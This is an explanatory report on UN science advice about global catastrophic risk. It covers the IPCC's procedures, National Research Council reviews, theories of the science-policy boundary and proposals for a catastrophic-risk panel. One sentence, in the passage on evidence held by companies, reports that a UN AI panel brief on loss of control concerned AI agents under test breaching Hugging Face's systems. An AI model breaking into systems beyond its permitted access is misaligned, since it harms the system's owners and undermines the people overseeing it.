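# Scientific credibility and political influence in UN science advice on global catastrophic risk

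## What do UN science advisory bodies do, and why is global catastrophic risk a hard subject for them?

UN science advisory bodies are groups of experts who review existing research and report on it to governments or the heads of UN agencies. They rarely do their own research. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports governments use when they negotiate over emissions. Others deal with the ozone layer, biodiversity, the oceans and, since 2025, artificial intelligence.

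Reports of this kind grew out of the scientific cooperation of the Cold War. The National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, studied UN science advice in *Knowledge and Diplomacy* (2002). Its account begins with the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when scientists in 67 nations took coordinated measurements around the world. The UN's own advisory bodies have been less stable. After a 1963 conference on technology for poorer countries, the UN created a committee of scientists to advise it. It replaced that committee after another conference in 1979, and governments abolished the replacement through the General Assembly in 1993.

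"Political influence" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. It can mean the effect of advice on what governments decide, which every advisory body wants and this report calls policy influence. It can also mean pressure from governments or other interested parties that changes findings for reasons other than evidence. Advisory bodies fear this kind, which this report calls political interference. Governments can be involved without interfering. A ministry that asks how far the sea will rise by 2050 shapes the work without affecting the answer, but it would be interfering if it got a high estimate removed because the number was awkward.

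In practice, it is hard to give governments a say over the questions without also letting them influence the answers, because the same meetings and drafts allow both. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that a body loses its scientific standing if governments are too involved, but produces findings policymakers cannot use if it is completely isolated from them.

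### The basic terms

An assessment is a report in which a group of experts reviews and judges existing research to answer decision makers' questions. The IPCC's reports on climate change are assessments. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) names three properties that a successful assessment needs, and a report on sea-level rise can illustrate all three.

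- **Credibility** is technical quality as the relevant experts judge it. The report has it if glaciologists and oceanographers accept its figures.
- **Salience** is relevance to the decisions that users face, as they see it. A coastal government planning a sea wall needs a figure for its own coast over the life of the wall, and a global average for the year 2300 will not help it much.
- **Legitimacy** is the fairness and impartiality of the process, as judged by its users and those affected. A small island state may doubt a report that experts from a few rich countries wrote among themselves, even if every number in it is right.

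All three are matters of perception. Scientists judge credibility, users judge salience, and users and everyone affected judge legitimacy. The same report can therefore satisfy one audience but not another.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm to human well-being, up to the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Nuclear war is a standard example. The explosions would kill people directly, and smoke could block sunlight and disrupt food production around the world.

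Researchers have proposed several numerical thresholds for "catastrophic" but haven't agreed on one. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, collects the main proposals. An early definition set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses. A later and widely used one requires the death of a tenth of the world's population, and a stricter proposal requires a quarter. COVID-19 may well meet the 10 million threshold, since it killed between 6 and 20 million people according to estimates cited in *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, forty times the highest of those estimates.

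In the form for its first survey on the subject, the UN stated that it endorses no single definition of "global risk" (United Nations, 2024). Its leaders also use the terms loosely. In September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Few researchers in the field would call inequality an existential threat, because it could not directly cause extinction or collapse, though it could make other dangers worse.

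### Four kinds of advisory body

UN advisory bodies differ in who picks the experts, who approves the final text, and who receives the advice. Most of the bodies relevant to catastrophic risk fall into four kinds.

| Kind of body | Example | Who appoints the experts | Who controls the text | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental panel | IPCC | A Bureau of scientists whom member governments elect | Authors write the full report; governments approve its summary sentence by sentence | Member governments |
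| Independent expert panel | UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel's members | UN member states |
| Board advising an executive head | Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | The executive head | The board, with no vote by governments | The executive head |
| Scientific committee of a treaty | Assessment panels of the ozone treaty | Co-chairs whom the treaty's member states endorse | The panels | The treaty's member states |

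The four kinds of body overlap. The IPCC, for instance, also supplies findings to the parties to the UN climate treaty. In all four kinds, the UN spreads seats among the world's regions. The National Research Council noted in 2002 that this principle of geographical equity guided the UN's procedures for getting advice as well as its politics. The principle helps make the bodies legitimate, but it narrows the choice of specialists when most of them work in a handful of countries.

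Each design has a characteristic weakness. Independent experts may find that nobody is obliged to listen to them. In 1969 the UN created GESAMP, an expert group on marine pollution whose scientists served as individuals. By 2002 more than 750 experts had taken part in its 32 working groups. But one of its subcommittees complained that there was no global body on the oceans to receive its advice, and blamed this for doubts about GESAMP's effectiveness. That explanation is plausible, although GESAMP had an obvious interest in it.

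A board that advises an executive head has one reader, so much depends on that person. The UN Environment Programme relied mainly on expert groups that its executive director convened. The National Research Council credited much of their success to the quality of the agency's leadership, supported by a competent secretariat.

Treaty committees are in a stronger position because their readers have decisions to make. The ozone treaty's panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals that damage it. These are roughly the issues the treaty's members have to settle. However, this kind of committee can exist only where there is a treaty.

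### Why catastrophic risks strain all four

Assessments summarise research, and there have been very few global catastrophes to study. Sundaram and Mani report that the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people on the highest estimate, or 5.4 per cent of humanity, which is well short of the threshold of a tenth. They count the Black Death as past that threshold, along with a prehistoric population collapse that some researchers link to the eruption of Mount Toba in Indonesia and others dispute.

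Even the Black Death is uncertain ground. Sundaram and Mani give estimates of more than half the world's population. Bressler and Alstott (2023), in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, proposed a UN panel for such dangers, and the full text of their proposal, *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, puts the toll at about 13 per cent. (The larger figure looks like an estimate for Europe alone.)

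With so few past cases to count, experts rely on models and judgement, and their estimates vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from volcanic eruptions this century at 1 in 10,000. Cassidy and Mani, who study volcanoes, argued in 2022 that the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation is as high as 1 in 6. The figures differ partly because Ord was estimating the chance that an eruption destroys humanity's long-term potential, a much worse outcome than a very large eruption. A panel would have to resolve this difference in definitions before it could look for agreement. Credibility is usually judged by whether the relevant experts accept the figures, but that test is of little use while they disagree about what the figures measure.

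The worst outcomes are unlikely but carry most of the expected harm, so a report that focuses on the most likely outcomes will leave out most of that harm. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 10 million people over a century, while another has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 4 billion. The expected toll of the unlikely hazard is 40 million, four times that of the certain one.

In a note published by the UN's disaster risk office, Stauffer and colleagues found that ordinary risk assessment gives priority to the most likely and frequent events. They asked specialists which of the 302 hazards in a UN catalogue could escalate into a global catastrophe, and identified ten using 254 responses, a literature review and two expert consultations. Climate change and AI were not among the ten, but they added both separately as processes that create or amplify other hazards. They also noted that the catalogue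 seemed to lack the AI hazards that catastrophe researchers often discuss. The results are expert opinion rather than measurement, but they show how much a general list of hazards can differ from a list of catastrophic ones.

Advisory bodies also depend on others for evidence. National governments and their militaries decide how and when nuclear weapons might be used, and they do not publish their plans for review. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no verification system. The World Health Organization relies on states to notify it of outbreaks that might become international emergencies. In AI, companies hold the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The brief's subject was a breach of the company Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was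 testing.

An asteroid impact could be as bad as anything on the list, yet the advisory system copes with the risk. In late 2024 astronomers put the chance that an asteroid named 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth at more than 1 per cent, the agreed threshold for activating an international warning network. The network shared its information with governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. Observatories in many countries could check the orbit, and no government or firm stood to gain from a particular answer. Secrecy and self-interest therefore hinder science advice more than the scale of a catastrophe does.

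Governments and companies have large interests at stake in most catastrophic risks. Findings about warming can affect the value of oil and gas reserves, and findings about nuclear winter can affect the defence doctrine of the nuclear powers. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed also hold the vetoes on the UN Security Council. Companies pay for much of the research on AI, and Oweke points out that four of the forty members of the UN's AI panel work mainly for large US technology firms.

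These pressures affect each kind of body differently. An intergovernmental panel gives the states with the most to lose a say over the wording of its reports. Independent experts can write what they like but cannot compel a ministry or a company to hand over data. A board advises an official who needs the cooperation of those same states. A treaty committee can do nothing about a hazard that no treaty covers, such as a huge volcanic eruption.

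### Proposals for a panel on the whole subject

As of late 2026, no UN body assesses global catastrophic risk as a whole. Sundaram and Mani found that governance is divided by hazard, with separate institutions for disease, nuclear weapons, asteroids and other threats. It is often unclear whether any of these institutions considers outcomes on a catastrophic scale. The closest thing to an assessment across hazards is a single briefing note by Stauffer and colleagues, which no standing body is responsible for updating.

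The UN's Global Risk Report is the nearest thing to a regular overview. The first edition came out in July 2025, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, and the second followed on 15 September 2026. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that the UN surveyed 1,300 people from government, business, civil society and the UN itself across 155 countries for the second edition. They rated 28 risks for likelihood, severity, timing and how ready international institutions are. Some 36 per cent expected a large-scale war within a year.

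The survey measures opinion, which changes with the news. The perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk in the survey, which the UN links to the six years that have passed since COVID-19. The drop is not evidence that pandemics have become less likely.

Several authors have argued for going further. *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) considers what part the UN might play. *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, a set of proposals addressing the Global Challenges Foundation's priorities, proposes short-term steps and substantial revisions of the UN Charter. It describes the revisions as probably the only way to permanently reduce catastrophic risks to safe levels.

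Bressler and Alstott designed a panel in detail. It would be an organ of the General Assembly, with one delegate per country. Volunteer experts would draft each report in about a year, compared with the five to eight years they give for an IPCC cycle. The reports would describe disagreements and unlikely outcomes instead of seeking consensus, and would recommend policies, which the IPCC may not do. The panel would cover inequality, poverty and similar problems only where they make a catastrophe more likely.

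Delegates would still vote on every line of the summary for policymakers, but a line would need the support of 90 per cent of them, whereas the IPCC requires consensus. A single state could no longer block a sentence, but a small group still could. If all 193 UN members voted, twenty would be enough, and NATO, an alliance built partly on nuclear deterrence, has 32 members. The rule might therefore do little to protect the text on nuclear war, at least.

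When the plan was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one critic objected that a panel modelled on the IPCC could make the subject as partisan as climate change, at a time when many voters resent international experts. The reply was that the IPCC had been a target of polarisation and not its cause, and that the similar UN body on biodiversity, created in 2012, had not polarised its own subject. The critic answered that American voters do not care enough about biodiversity to fight over it. Neither side had data, and the biodiversity case seems a weak guide to nuclear weapons or AI.

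The proposal has gone no further. Its author wrote in the same discussion that he knew of nobody working to implement it. Governments still propose panels one subject at a time. The latest is an International Panel on Inequality, which Brazil, Norway, South Africa and Spain promoted at an event in New York on 23 September 2026, according to the UN News article *Could a New Global Panel Defuse Inequality's 'Ticking Time Bomb'?* (2026).

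## What tension did the National Research Council find in UN science advice?

In a 2002 study of UN advisory bodies and a 2007 study of environmental assessments, the National Research Council examined the tension between producing advice that governments will use and advice that scientists will trust. It concluded in both that governments should help set the questions but leave the answers to experts. The evidence for this approach is weaker than its wide acceptance suggests.

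### The 2002 review of UN bodies

The science adviser to the US Secretary of State requested the National Research Council report *Knowledge and Diplomacy* ahead of the UN's 2002 summit on sustainable development. A committee of four under Robert Frosch, a former head of NASA, surveyed more than 40 UN bodies, concentrating on those that dealt with water, energy, fisheries and oceans. According to the preface, the committee found no agreed standard for judging these bodies and very little information about what their advice had achieved. It therefore asked science academies and similar organisations how they produced advice, and built a standard from their answers and the US academies' own practice.

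The review therefore assesses only procedures. It can show that a UN body did not work as an academy does, but not that governments got worse advice as a result.

The chapter containing the standard, the National Research Council's *Elements of Science Advice*, describes how to answer a single question for a decision maker:

1. The users and a science adviser agree on a task that experts can carry out. If an official wants to know whether a fisheries regulator is performing well, the adviser turns this into questions about targets, data and monitoring.
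2. The adviser recruits a committee for that task alone. Its members serve as individuals, and they cover a range of regions, disciplines and views.
3. Members declare their biases and financial interests. An expert with a conflict of interest can give evidence instead of joining. If nearly all the experts have one, as in genetic engineering at the time, the committee should balance them against each other and make their interests known.
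4. The committee gathers evidence in the open but deliberates in private, free of outside instructions, threats or rewards.
5. The whole committee approves the report, and members who still disagree can attach a signed dissent.
6. Outside reviewers look for errors and gaps. Somebody who took no part in the work checks that the committee has dealt with their comments.
7. The committee delivers the report to the users, explains it to them and publishes it.

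Users have a strong say in the first step but none in the committee's deliberations. In the committee's experience, the most serious problems come at the start of the process, when advisers turn a policy problem into scientific questions, and at the end, when they turn the findings into something officials can use. Scientists and governments also have to work together at these two points.

Most UN bodies did badly against this standard. The National Research Council found that the UN had for decades stressed geographical representation "with little consideration for scientific credibility", although this was starting to change. The committee called the management of bias and conflict one of the weakest parts of UN practice. Agencies relied on a few consultants, and their workshops and commissioned reports mixed scientific assessment with political interests. UN staff were also under pressure.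 Governments lent many of them to the organisation, and candidates for senior posts needed their home country's endorsement. Some governments distrusted the staff's documents so much that their delegates wrote separate ones.

In some treaty systems, the same officials sat on both the scientific body and the governing body it advised. The National Research Council pointed out that this overlap makes the governing body more likely to adopt the advice, which can look like success while hiding doubts about the quality of the advice. The share of recommendations that governments accept is therefore a poor measure of an advisory body.

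In the talks that led to the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, governments called for the best available science. The National Research Council found that nobody made a systematic effort to review that science. Much of the scientific input came from the government delegates negotiating the treaty. The committee thought the reasons were partly political, since governments hesitated to allow international scrutiny of areas they considered strategic.

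The UN needs to consider more than eminence when it chooses scientists to advise it. In negotiations on desertification, campaigning and other non-governmental groups with limited scientific expertise had more influence than the scientific committees. Those committees consisted largely of researchers from industrialised countries, which the National Research Council said had undermined their legitimacy.

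The IPCC came out best. The committee described it as an unparalleled example of science advice within the UN and offered it as a model for other bodies. But it also wrote that the panel was "not entirely independent", because governments had already had some input into its results. These judgements are consistent only if some government involvement is acceptable, and the committee never said how much. (It was also careless about what the IPCC does. It credited the panel with recommending actions to governments, which the panel may not do.)

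The committee made five recommendations. UN governing bodies with large responsibilities for sustainable development should each create an office of the science adviser, and these offices should adopt and publicise procedures like those above. The UN should help member states build their own advisory systems and recruit scientists from them. Agency heads and assemblies should commission advice from established independent organisations. Assemblies should also make more use of assessment bodies such as the IPCC.

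The academies stood to gain from the recommendation on outside advice. The National Research Council named two organisations that could do the work, and the world's science academies had set up one of them, the InterAcademy Council, only two years earlier. A committee of academy scientists was also likely to conclude that the UN should work more like an academy, though that does not make the recommendation bad advice.

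David Dickson, writing for the science and development news site SciDev.Net in 2002, welcomed most of the review but thought it neglected the "murky territory" between science and politics. Scientists can say whether chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosols, destroy ozone, but they cannot say in purely scientific terms whether genetically modified crops harm the environment, because the answer depends partly on social and cultural judgements. A better procedure for choosing scientists does not help much with such questions.

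### The argument of the 2007 review

The National Research Council addressed part of this gap five years later in *Analysis of Global Change Assessments*. The US Climate Change Science Program, which coordinated climate research across 13 government agencies, requested the report because it wanted to learn from earlier assessments. A committee of twelve compared eight of them: the ozone assessments, the IPCC, two global studies of biodiversity and ecosystems, a study of the Arctic climate, a commission of the German parliament, and two US efforts. Committee members had studied, used or taken part in such assessments.

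According to the National Research Council's *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, the chapter that reviews the research literature, people trust a process if they share the values of those who run it or can see that it penalises misconduct. Scientists generally have both reasons to trust each other's work, since they share norms of evidence and rely on peer review and replication to expose cheating. Many politicians, companies and campaigners have less confidence in these safeguards, and most cannot check the science themselves, so they judge an assessment by the institution and process behind it.

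The people who request an assessment know what they have to decide. If scientists work without them, the report may address the wrong questions and so be less salient. But if the requesters seem to control the process, other people will suspect them of getting the answers they wanted, and the report will lose credibility and legitimacy even if nobody changed its findings.

As a remedy, the National Research Council said users could ask for new topics as their needs change, but authors should not change their conclusions to suit users. It said both groups should agree on an explicit boundary when they design the assessment and keep to it throughout.

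The boundary matters most during review. Credibility depends heavily on checking the text against the underlying data at this stage, which is also when governments see findings that may be awkward for them. The National Research Council concluded that if governments review a report, its expert authors must keep a "veto right" over the scientific content. Governments can comment on any sentence and the authors must respond, but the authors decide what the evidence shows.

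The committee's model was the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment, which the foreign ministers of the eight Arctic countries had authorised. Scientists reviewed the draft first, and governments and other interested groups joined later. Officials and scientists then wrote the executive summary together. According to the National Research Council, scientists had the final say on the scientific conclusions and government representatives on the policy options. The committee reported no resulting perception that governments had influenced the science. That is encouraging, but eight governments with a shared interest in one region are easier to satisfy than the whole UN membership.

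The scheme has a gap because someone has to decide which sentences are scientific, and a government that wants to remove a sentence can always say it is about policy. The committee suggested using a balanced team of review monitors as referees, drawn from both science and policy, who had no part in writing the report. This would help, but governments at the UN would probably also want a say in choosing the referees.

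The committee took its example of a badly drawn boundary from its own sponsor, the US Climate Change Science Program. The programme was producing 21 reports, each of which needed approval from high-level government officials. The National Research Council wrote that this raised the question of whether the users controlled the conclusions as well as the questions. The programme published the versions of each report from before and after review, so anybody could see what had changed. Scepticism remained, partly because the government also paid for the work. The programme replied that it would take the findings into account in future assessments.

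Publishing both versions is easy and would expose crude interference, but it cannot show what authors left out of the first draft because they expected officials to object.

An earlier US climate assessment had got into trouble for the opposite reason. Its clear and strong mandate from one administration helped it only while that administration was in office, because the next one could dismiss it as politically motivated.

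No single boundary between science and politics suits every country. The German parliament's commission put politicians and scientists on the same body. Politicians got new findings quickly, but party differences and some members' lack of expertise made agreement harder. The National Research Council doubted that such a body would be credible in the United States, where scientists assume that credibility requires independence from policy. This is difficult for the UN, whose reports have to satisfy both audiences that accept close political involvement and audiences that expect independence.

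### Why it is easier to describe nature than to assess impacts and responses

The tension is weaker in what the committee called process assessments, which describe the state of the natural world and the causes of change. They address questions such as how fast an ice sheet is melting. Scientists have established ways of settling disputes over such questions, the authors do not have to weigh one group's losses against another's, and the relevant experts are a fairly well-defined group. The National Research Council found that, for these reasons, many process assessments had succeeded.

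Impact assessments are harder because saying what melting ice will do to people requires knowledge of particular coasts, industries and ways of life, and much of this knowledge is held by the people who live there. Authors also have to make value judgements. Suppose that a rising sea will destroy a port worth $10 billion and a village of 300 people whose families have lived there for centuries. Any ranking of these losses depends on how much weight the authors give to money, homes and fairness, and all the formal methods for setting such weights are controversial. Scientists therefore have weaker grounds for refusing governments a say in these assessments.

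Response assessments, which cover what people could do about a problem, raise similar questions about who wins and who loses. But the committee thought them easier than impact assessments, because scenarios allow authors to separate them from the natural science. One group works out how emissions might change, and another calculates what each path would do to the climate. Who needs a say also depends on the response. When industry needed a new coolant for refrigerators, the agreement of the affected firms was largely enough, whereas a switch to nuclear power would affect the public much more widely.

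Even a description of nature can become political if enough depends on it. The National Research Council noted that people often present disagreements about values as disagreements about facts. A company that fears the cost of emission cuts may attack the temperature record instead of arguing openly about who should pay. Research on nuclear winter can be attacked in the same way because it bears on defence doctrine.

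### Is the trade-off real?

The evidence for both of the argument's claims has problems. The main evidence that isolation reduces salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, which members of the biodiversity treaty declined to endorse because they had not asked for it. But the assessment was also underfunded and extremely long, and it neglected the sharing of benefits from biodiversity, which mattered greatly to poorer countries. The National Research Council accepted that more contact with the treaty's members would not automatically have won them over.

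The evidence that government control reduces credibility consists mostly of scientists' complaints about the US reports and the IPCC's summaries. The committee presented no survey of how many scientists had lost confidence, and no comparison of similar reports with and without government approval. It also said that the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve, was widely accepted as a credible source, so any damage from approval had not ruined the panel's reputation.

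The ozone panels seem to have combined involvement with credibility, so more of one does not necessarily mean less of the other. The National Research Council credited them with "extreme autonomy" and a relationship with decision makers close enough to keep their work relevant. But the committee chose its eight cases partly for their variety, and it relied on its own judgement to explain why some did better. Because the cases differ in subject, budget and audience, they cannot isolate the effect of one rule.

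The tension seems real but narrower than the word "trade-off" suggests. Governments can explain what they need to know, and when, with little harm to credibility. The conflict is over who has the final say on findings, which the expert veto is meant to address.

Control over the questions can also do harm. An assessment might cover the effects of climate change and ways to adapt but leave out how to cut emissions. The National Research Council thought this could be "a perfectly rational design", but it could also be a way to avoid an unwelcome subject. A nuclear power that kept nuclear winter off a panel's work programme would not need to edit the panel's summary. For catastrophic risks, such omissions may be a more serious danger than edits to the text, and a veto over the text does not prevent them.

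### Four theories of the boundary

Researchers who study science and government disagree about where the boundary should go, and about whether it exists at all.

In the influential paper *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues argued that advice is most likely to affect decisions if its users find it credible, salient and legitimate, but that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually weaken the others. The UN's practice of spreading seats among regions can have this effect. They recommended actively managing the boundary between science and policy by keeping scientists and officials talking, translating between them and mediating when they clash. They thought organisations do this best if they are accountable to both sides. A panel's secretariat would meet this condition if it answered to a scientific board as well as to member governments.

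The theory is hard to test because researchers usually study a report after they know whether governments acted on it. They may then call the report salient and legitimate because it had influence, which makes the theory impossible to disprove. For a fair test, researchers could ask scientists and officials to rate each report's salience and legitimacy when it is published, then check years later which reports had affected decisions.

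The political scientist Peter Haas wanted more distance between science and politics. He is known for the idea of epistemic communities, networks of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what to do about it. In his studies of pollution in the Mediterranean, he argued that such a network had helped rival governments cooperate. *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004) argues that science has the most influence if experts reach a consensus in isolation from politics and governments discuss the consequences afterwards. This order protects the findings from bargaining and gives governments fewer grounds to say that a rival wrote them.

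The Global Biodiversity Assessment followed roughly this order, and governments set it aside. Haas could reply that an epistemic community needs allies inside ministries, which the biodiversity scientists may have lacked. A bigger problem for his approach is that experts on new or poorly understood dangers, such as very large volcanic eruptions or advanced AI, may not agree for decades, and governments will have to make decisions in the meantime.

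Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argues that there is no clean line between science and policy. The National Research Council cited her work repeatedly when it argued for a negotiated boundary between the two. In *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), she examined disputes over how US agencies regulated chemicals that might cause cancer. An agency has to decide, for example, how far tumours in rats count as evidence of danger to humans. Those involved drew the line in different places, often where it gave them more control over the decision. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of expert committees that advised US regulators, she found that the committees did more than report facts, and that good advice depended on negotiating this line.

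Catastrophic risks raise the same difficulty. Suppose a panel finds a 1 in 100 chance that warming will cause world food supplies to collapse. The number is a scientific estimate, while a call to ban coal would be a policy recommendation. But whether the estimate should go on the first page of the summary or in chapter nine depends on how much weight readers should give to unlikely disasters, which science alone cannot determine.

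Governments could misuse Jasanoff's view. If the line between science and policy is always open to negotiation, a government can present interference as more negotiation, and authors lose their simplest ground for refusing it. Even if the line is blurred, some cases fall clearly on one side. A measured temperature, for example, is a matter of science even if a minister dislikes it. Jasanoff did not deny this, and she thought that drawing a boundary could be useful, but her work is more useful for explaining disputes than for deciding when an author should refuse.

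In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. moved the discussion from findings to options by describing four roles for experts. He illustrated them with a visitor who asks where to eat. A "pure scientist" offers general facts about nutrition, a "science arbiter" answers the visitor's factual questions, an "issue advocate" recommends one restaurant, and an "honest broker" provides a guide to all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose. Pielke mainly criticised hidden advocacy, in which experts argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He thought honest brokering suited committees better than individuals, because a committee can include people who favour different options.

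No guide is complete, though, and choosing what to include is political. A panel on AI would have to decide whether to list a ban on the most advanced systems alongside voluntary safety standards. Leaving out the ban would favour AI companies, but some governments would accuse the panel of campaigning if it were included.

Offering options does not protect an adviser either. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment analysed technical issues for legislators but left decisions to them. Its work challenged official thinking on subjects such as missile defence. Dickson wrote that many people saw this success as one reason a cost-cutting Congress closed the office in 1995.

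## How does the IPCC divide control between scientists and governments?

For most of a report's preparation, the IPCC works as the National Research Council recommended, with governments helping to set the questions and scientists writing the answers. It departs from that model at the end, when governments must agree on every sentence of the summary, the part that policymakers are most likely to read.

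### Why governments wanted an intergovernmental panel

In 1985 scientists at a conference in Villach, Austria, warned that greenhouse gases could cause more warming by the middle of the 21st century than humans had ever experienced. They attended as individuals, and the members of a small advisory group that followed up their work also served as individuals. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, wanted to move quickly towards a treaty like the one on ozone.

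The US government was divided. According to Shardul Agrawala's 1998 history of the panel's origins, the Environmental Protection Agency supported a treaty, while the Department of Energy thought the Villach findings inadequate and wanted government experts to do the assessment. Both could accept an intergovernmental assessment as a compromise. It gave sceptics time and a say in the process, and supporters of a treaty could hope that governments would find it hard to reject findings they had endorsed.

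The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988, and any country that belongs to either can join. Its first report came out in 1990. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) credits its reports with helping to bring about the 1992 UN climate treaty.

### From the outline to the final draft

An IPCC assessment has three main reports, each by a separate working group. The first covers the physical science of climate change, the second its impacts and ways to adapt, and the third ways to limit it. A shorter Synthesis Report then combines them. The procedures for preparing these reports date from 1999, and the IPCC (2011) revised them substantially at a meeting in Kampala.

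Governments elect the Bureau by secret ballot, with a quota of seats for each region. Each working group has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and one co-chair's country pays for a support staff of about five to ten people. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the panel by the world's science academies, found that only developed countries had been willing to pay. The co-chair from the paying country generally had a particularly strong voice in the working group. Rich governments therefore have some informal influence over the scientific leadership.

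Scientists, officials and other users of the reports then draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate the participants, and the Bureau selects them. The plenary decides whether to commission the report and settles its outline, schedule and budget. (Governments have been unable to agree on the schedule for the seventh assessment.)

This gives governments firm control over the questions. The InterAcademy Council thought the outline became fixed too early, which made it hard to include new science. Governments also tended to ask about subjects with little research, such as the cost of adapting to climate change. The council suggested letting scientists make some adjustments to the outline without waiting for another plenary.

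Next, governments nominate experts as authors through a national contact office, and observer organisations and the Bureau can also propose names. The Bureau members responsible for each working group then choose the authors. They can also pick people whom nobody nominated but whose published work they know. Each team should include a range of views and regions, men and women, newcomers and people who worked on earlier reports, and at least one author from a developing country. For the sixth assessment, the Bureau chose 721 authors and review editors from 2,858 nominations, or about one in four.

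Governments therefore influence who the candidates are but do not make the final choice. Their influence matters most where few other organisations nominate candidates. Scientists from developing countries told the InterAcademy Council that their governments did not always nominate the best people, either because officials did not know who they were or because politics mattered more than qualifications.

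The authors, who are unpaid, write the chapters from existing research. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Since the fourth assessment, the working groups have invited experts to sign up online as reviewers, so a scientist does not need a government's support to comment. Governments receive the first draft for information only. They review the second draft alongside the experts for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments.

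Most comments come from experts. The InterAcademy Council counted about 37,000 comments on the second working group's report for the fourth assessment, about 4,000 of them from governments. The authors must consider every comment, but they have the final say on their chapters.

Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have dealt properly with reviewers' comments and described genuine controversies. The editors can advise the authors but cannot rewrite the text. Once the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected.

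The review editors are less independent than the monitors the National Research Council proposed in 2007. The Bureau selects them, and some are Bureau members themselves. The InterAcademy Council pointed out that the co-chairs who lead the writing of a report therefore help choose the people who oversee its review. It suggested that a separate group of experts or an international scientific body could take over this task, but did not formally recommend it.

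### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse the finished documents in three ways, which the IPCC distinguishes in a guide to its procedures.

| Form of endorsement | What it applies to | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summaries for Policymakers | Discuss and agree on the text line by line, in consultation with the authors |
| Adoption | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, usually 30 to 50 pages | Discuss and agree on it section by section, about a page or less at a time |
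| Acceptance | The full chapters of a working group report | Agree that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line |

An accepted report must state on its cover that governments have not approved it in detail. Governments therefore do not have to defend every sentence in a thousand-page volume, and authors do not have to negotiate the wording with them.

The co-chairs are responsible for drafting the Summary for Policymakers while the authors work on the chapters. Governments comment on the summary in writing twice, then meet for several days to approve it. O'Reilly and colleagues, who interviewed authors and observed meetings throughout the sixth assessment, found that editing for consensus sometimes made the summary less clear. But they thought the intensive process gave it an authority that helps international climate action.

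The main protection for the science is a rule that the summary must be consistent with the chapters. Co-chairs and authors use it to reject changes that the evidence does not support. The panel has strengthened their position. Under the older procedures, which the National Research Council reprinted in 2002, delegates could ask the leading authors for "technical assistance" in checking consistency. Since 2011, the rules have stated that these authors should be consulted to ensure that the summary fully matches the main report.

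However, this rule prevents false statements better than it prevents omissions. A summary that leaves out an alarming finding can still be consistent with the chapters. The choice of findings can also make a summary more alarming than the chapters. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found that the second working group's summary for the fourth assessment put more weight on the harmful effects of climate change than the full report did, an approach governments had agreed to.

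The authors may also change the chapters to match the approved summary, even after governments have accepted the chapters. This is sensible if delegates have found a clearer way to express a result, but it could also introduce a political compromise into the scientific text. As a safeguard, the authors must give the panel a written list of these changes.

Because all governments can take part in a working group's approval session, the full panel cannot reopen the summary afterwards. It can only note substantial disagreements and formally accept the report.

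The IPCC seeks consensus at every stage but does not strictly require it. Under its governing principles, as amended (IPCC 2013), delegates who cannot agree must explain their differing views, and the panel records these on request. Scientific disagreements go into the report, while disagreements about policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. A single government therefore has no formal veto over a summary. In practice, delegates try hard to find wording that everyone can accept, so a persistent objector still has a lot of power.

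IPCC authors must record scientifically or technically valid views even when they do not fit the consensus. If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them.

### What "policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive" allows

The IPCC's governing principles state that its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", although they may deal with facts that bear on particular policies. In practice this leaves authors considerable freedom. They can state how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 2°C, and how much a carbon tax would cost and achieve, but they cannot tell governments to aim for 2°C or introduce the tax. The third working group depends on this distinction because its subject is how people could limit climate change.

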